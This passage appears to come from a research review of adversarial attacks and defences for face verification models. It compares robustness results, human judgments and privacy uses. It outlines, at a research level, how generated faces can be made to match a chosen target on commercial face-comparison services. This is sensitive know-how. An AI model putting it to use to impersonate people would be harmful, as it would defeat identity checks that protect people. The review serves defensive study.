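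The test used 372 same-person pairs, 216 from LFW and 156 from VGG-Face, a collection of celebrity photographs. Shapira and colleagues set the thresholds to give a false match rate of 1%. The table shows the share of pairs that each ResNet accepted when the attacker knew its parameters. DOA is the defence that trains on adversarial rectangles. The last row shows the share of correct answers from people, who saw pairs from both collections.

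| | Unedited | β = 1 | β = 1.5 | β = 2 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW, ordinary | 99.1% | 93.5% | 83.8% | 70.8% | 39.5% |
| LFW, DOA | 99.1% | 94.9% | 80.6% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| LFW, STYLEAT | 99.5% | 97.7% | 91.7% | 84.3% | 50.7% |
| VGG-Face, ordinary | 100.0% | 84.0% | 72.4% | 59.6% | 34.6% |
| VGG-Face, DOA | 99.4% | 82.7% | 69.9% | 55.8% | 28.9% |
| VGG-Face, STYLEAT | 100.0% | 88.5% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 35.3% |
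| People | about 85% | 64.8% | 57.3% | 48.2% | 33.2% |

On LFW, STYLEAT saved 29 of the 216 pairs at β = 2 and 24 at β = 3. On VGG-Face, it saved one of 156 pairs at β = 3. The confidence intervals for STYLEAT and the ordinary model do not overlap on LFW at β = 1.5 or above, but they overlap at every budget on VGG-Face. The benefit is therefore well supported on LFW but uncertain on VGG-Face.

In their introduction, Shapira and colleagues claim a larger gain against BoundStyle, of up to 28.6 points. The largest gain in their white-box results is 15.3 points, for another network, RepVGG, on LFW at β = 2. Gains are larger when the attacker doesn't know about the defence and designs the edit against the ordinary model.

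STYLEAT did not reduce the share of unedited pairs accepted, but the test was lenient because it allowed a false match rate of 1%, 10,000 times the one-in-a-million rate at which ROC reports its border results. With only 216 pairs, it would also probably miss a drop of a fraction of a percentage point. Shapira and colleagues tested only dodging, so they don't show whether impersonation is easier against the defended models. A model that learns to ignore changes in age and face shape might confuse close relatives more often, which a test on pairs of look-alikes could reveal.

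### Some edits change the person

Human judgments cast doubt on the results at larger budgets. People judged just over half of the edited pairs to show different people at β = 2, and about two thirds at β = 3. Many of these edits therefore fail the condition that the identity remain clear. A model with high robust accuracy at β = 3 matches faces that most people would say belong to different people.

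Shapira and colleagues describe the highest budgets as stress tests, not realistic conditions. At β = 1, where most people still saw the same person, the ordinary ResNet already accepted 93.5% of the LFW pairs and 84.0% of the VGG-Face pairs. STYLEAT accepted nine more pairs on LFW and seven more on VGG-Face.

A person who answers "different" may be wrong, as people were for about 15% of the unedited pairs. The participants were a convenience sample and had to choose "same" or "different" even when unsure. Their answers show that recognition became harder as β increased, but they don't show the budget at which an edit creates a new person.

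BoundStyle's edits also transferred well between models. On LFW, an edit designed on one model succeeded on others about 76% as often as on the original, compared with 43% for DiffPrivate. This may be because face models share weaknesses, or because some edits make the face look like somebody else's, in which case every accurate model should reject the match.

### Does pixel-level training help?

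Shapira and colleagues trained the same ResNet with and without the pixel part of the loss to find out what PGD adds. The table gives the white-box accuracy of both versions on LFW. DiffPrivate's budget is measured in the latent code of a diffusion model, so its values are not comparable with β.

| Attack | Budget | Without pixel training | With pixel training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoundStyle | 1 | 98.6% | 97.7% |
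| | 1.5 | 90.7% | 91.7% |
| | 2 | 83.8% | 84.3% |
| | 3 | 51.9% | 50.7% |
| DiffPrivate | 4 | 79.6% | 86.6% |
| | 5 | 46.3% | 54.2% |
| | 6 | 38.0% | 47.2% |

Pixel training improved or worsened the result against BoundStyle by about one percentage point, or one to three of the 216 pairs. It improved the result against DiffPrivate by up to 9.3 points, or 20 pairs.

The difference probably arises because DiffPrivate adds fine pixel noise as well as visible edits. JPEG compression and similar filters, which remove fine detail but leave age and pose alone, weakened DiffPrivate considerably and BoundStyle very little. Frequency analysis also showed that over 90% of the energy in BoundStyle's changes was in smooth, large-scale patterns, while DiffPrivate's changes contained much more fine detail. An evaluator who tested only against DiffPrivate could therefore mistake resistance to noise for resistance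 to changes in the face.

This is the most direct evidence so far about whether PGD training carries over to semantic edits of faces, and the gain against BoundStyle was close to zero. But the experiment added PGD to a model already training on edited faces, and PGD might help more on its own, when the model has no better examples to learn from. The experiment also used only two PGD steps, which is few even with a budget of 24 levels.

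Shapira and colleagues did not train a model on pixel changes alone, but they offer DOA as a close substitute. DOA raised the ResNet's accuracy against DiffPrivate on LFW by 12.9 points at a budget of 5, but lowered its accuracy against BoundStyle at most budgets, by up to 6 points. DOA is an imperfect substitute because its training examples contain strong patterns inside a rectangle rather than faint noise across the whole face. Still, both results suggest that a model has to train on changes in facial features to resist them.

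DiffPure defends a face model without retraining it. It adds noise to each photograph and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, which is meant to remove the attack too. DiffPure raised accuracy by up to 36.6 points against DiffPrivate but lowered it by up to 6 points against BoundStyle. Removing noise does not reverse artificial ageing, and redrawing the face may move it further from the enrolled photograph.

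The attacker in the DiffPure test did not know about the defence, which can make a large difference. At DiffPrivate's highest budget, the RepVGG model trained with STYLEAT accepted 88.9% of LFW pairs when the attacker designed the edits against the ordinary model, but 50.0% when the edits targeted the defended one. DiffPure's gain could also shrink under an adaptive attack, as PixelDefend's did under one by Athalye and colleagues.

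All these attackers submit digital images. The study does not cover made-up or edited faces photographed with a camera, although Shapira and colleagues suggest that their results give an upper bound on what similar physical changes could achieve. That bound holds only for changes that the generator can imitate. A traveller at a border gate can turn his head or wear make-up but cannot submit an image generated from a chosen point in StyleGAN3's latent space, so the results apply more directly to services that accept uploaded photographs.

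### Generated faces that match somebody else

Kim and colleagues attack face verification by generating a face that the system matches to a chosen target, even though it looks like a different person. For example, the generated face may be a woman's when the target is a man.

Kim and colleagues argue that the embeddings of faces with a shared attribute, such as being female, include a lower-dimensional sphere within the embedding space. If this sphere spans k of the 512 dimensions, the average squared cosine between a randomly chosen target embedding and its nearest point on the sphere is k/512. For k = 128, this gives a cosine of about 0.5, or an angle of 60°. Many face models accept two faces as a match at angles of up to about 70°, so the attack can match the target with a face generated from that nearest point.

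Against a commercial service, the attacker needs only the similarity scores between the target's photograph and 100 faces prepared in advance. On Amazon's face comparison service, the attack succeeded in up to 93.9% of attempts at the default threshold. At the much stricter threshold that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, it succeeded in up to 13.7%, and in up to 41.0% on another set of photographs. An automatic classifier checked whether each generated face had the intended attribute, so Kim and colleagues did not directly measure how many viewers would see two different people.

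They also tested the adversarially trained models from RobFR and Paik's certified model. The table gives the range of success rates over five attributes. The strict threshold allows one false match in 1,000, and the loose one gives the highest accuracy on LFW. "With scores" means the attacker used the target system's similarity scores, and "without scores" means the attacker relied on their own model.

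| Model | Strict: genuine pairs accepted | Strict: attack with scores | Strict: attack without scores | Loose: strangers accepted | Loose: attack without scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ArcFace loss | 38.9% | 0% | 0.5–4.0% | 7.2% | 9.3–39.7% |
| PGD, CosFace loss | 28.5% | 0% | 0.2–1.2% | 9.7% | 6.9–22.4% |
| TRADES, ArcFace loss | 12.8% | 0% | 0.9–12.2% | 16.6% | 47.1–82.6% |
| TRADES, CosFace loss | 51.9% | 0% | 0.4–2.2% | 8.7% | 4.1–19.7% |
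| Certified (Paik) | 84.0% | 75.7–91.2% | 11.6–39.3% | 3.2% | 31.7–67.3% |

The certified model, whose certificate does not cover generated faces, failed in most attempts that used its scores.

The zeros for the adversarially trained models are weak evidence of robustness, because at the strict threshold these models also rejected between 48% and 87% of genuine pairs. At the loose threshold, the TRADES model with the ArcFace loss matched up to 82.6% of the generated faces, but it also accepted 16.6% of ordinary strangers, so the attack does not account for all of these matches. The TRADES model with the CosFace loss did better. It matched 4.1% to 19.7% of the generated faces, not far from the 8.7% of ordinary strangers it accepted.

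The attack did worse against the adversarially trained models when it used their scores, although extra information should help an attacker. Kim and colleagues suggest that these scores misdirect the attack because their distribution is so different from that of the scores from the attacker's own model. The zeros may therefore reflect a mismatch between the two models. An adaptive attacker could try using an adversarially trained model instead, which they did not test.

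Training for a stricter threshold looks more promising. Kim and colleagues built a prototype whose embeddings of the same person lie closer together, which raised its cosine threshold from about 0.2 to at least 0.3. The prototype accepted generated faces as matches in 2.5% to 15.5% of attempts, compared with over 96% for two ordinary models. However, the geometric argument gives an average cosine of 0.44 for the 100 dimensions they used, which is above 0.3, so the higher threshold alone may not explain the drop. An attack adapted to the prototype might also do better.

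### When the edit protects privacy

A dodging attack can also protect people who do not want strangers or companies to identify them from photographs. Fawkes (2020) and LowKey (2021) slightly alter photographs before their owners post them, so that a company that collects the pictures has trouble recognising the same people later. DiffPrivate also began as a privacy tool. For its users, a face model's robust accuracy measures how often the protection fails.

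Adversarial training can therefore defeat these tools. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Radiya-Dixit and colleagues stress that a user has to choose the alteration before posting a picture, while the company can retrain its model afterwards, even on examples made with the same tool. A public tool makes this easier because the company can run it on as many photographs as it likes.

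Shapira and colleagues' results show how much protection a user could lose. With DiffPrivate edits at the highest budget, the ordinary RepVGG model failed to recognise 62% of the LFW pairs. The STYLEAT version failed on only 11%, though it had never trained on DiffPrivate. The edits did not target this version. A stronger edit might restore some protection, but people already recognised only 47% of pairs at this budget, and most users want their friends to know who is in the picture.

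Adversarial training can also protect privacy. Rosberg, Englund and colleagues studied software that replaces each face in a video with an invented one but keeps its pose and expression (*Adversarial Attacks and Identity Leakage in De-Identification Systems*, 2026). The software computes the original face's embedding with ArcFace and uses it to choose a different identity. An altered input can disrupt this step and leave the original person recognisable in the output.

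Without an attack, six face models recognised the original person in an average of 0.2% of outputs, at a false match rate of 1 in 1,000. The average rose to 20.1% when the attacker had the ArcFace model and to 8.5% when the attacker used CosFace as a substitute. Rosberg and colleagues then fine-tuned a copy of ArcFace to give altered photographs the same embeddings as the originals. They report that this reduced leakage from distortions such as artificial snow and fog, and that a simple filter removing fine detail weakened attacks based on pixel noise.
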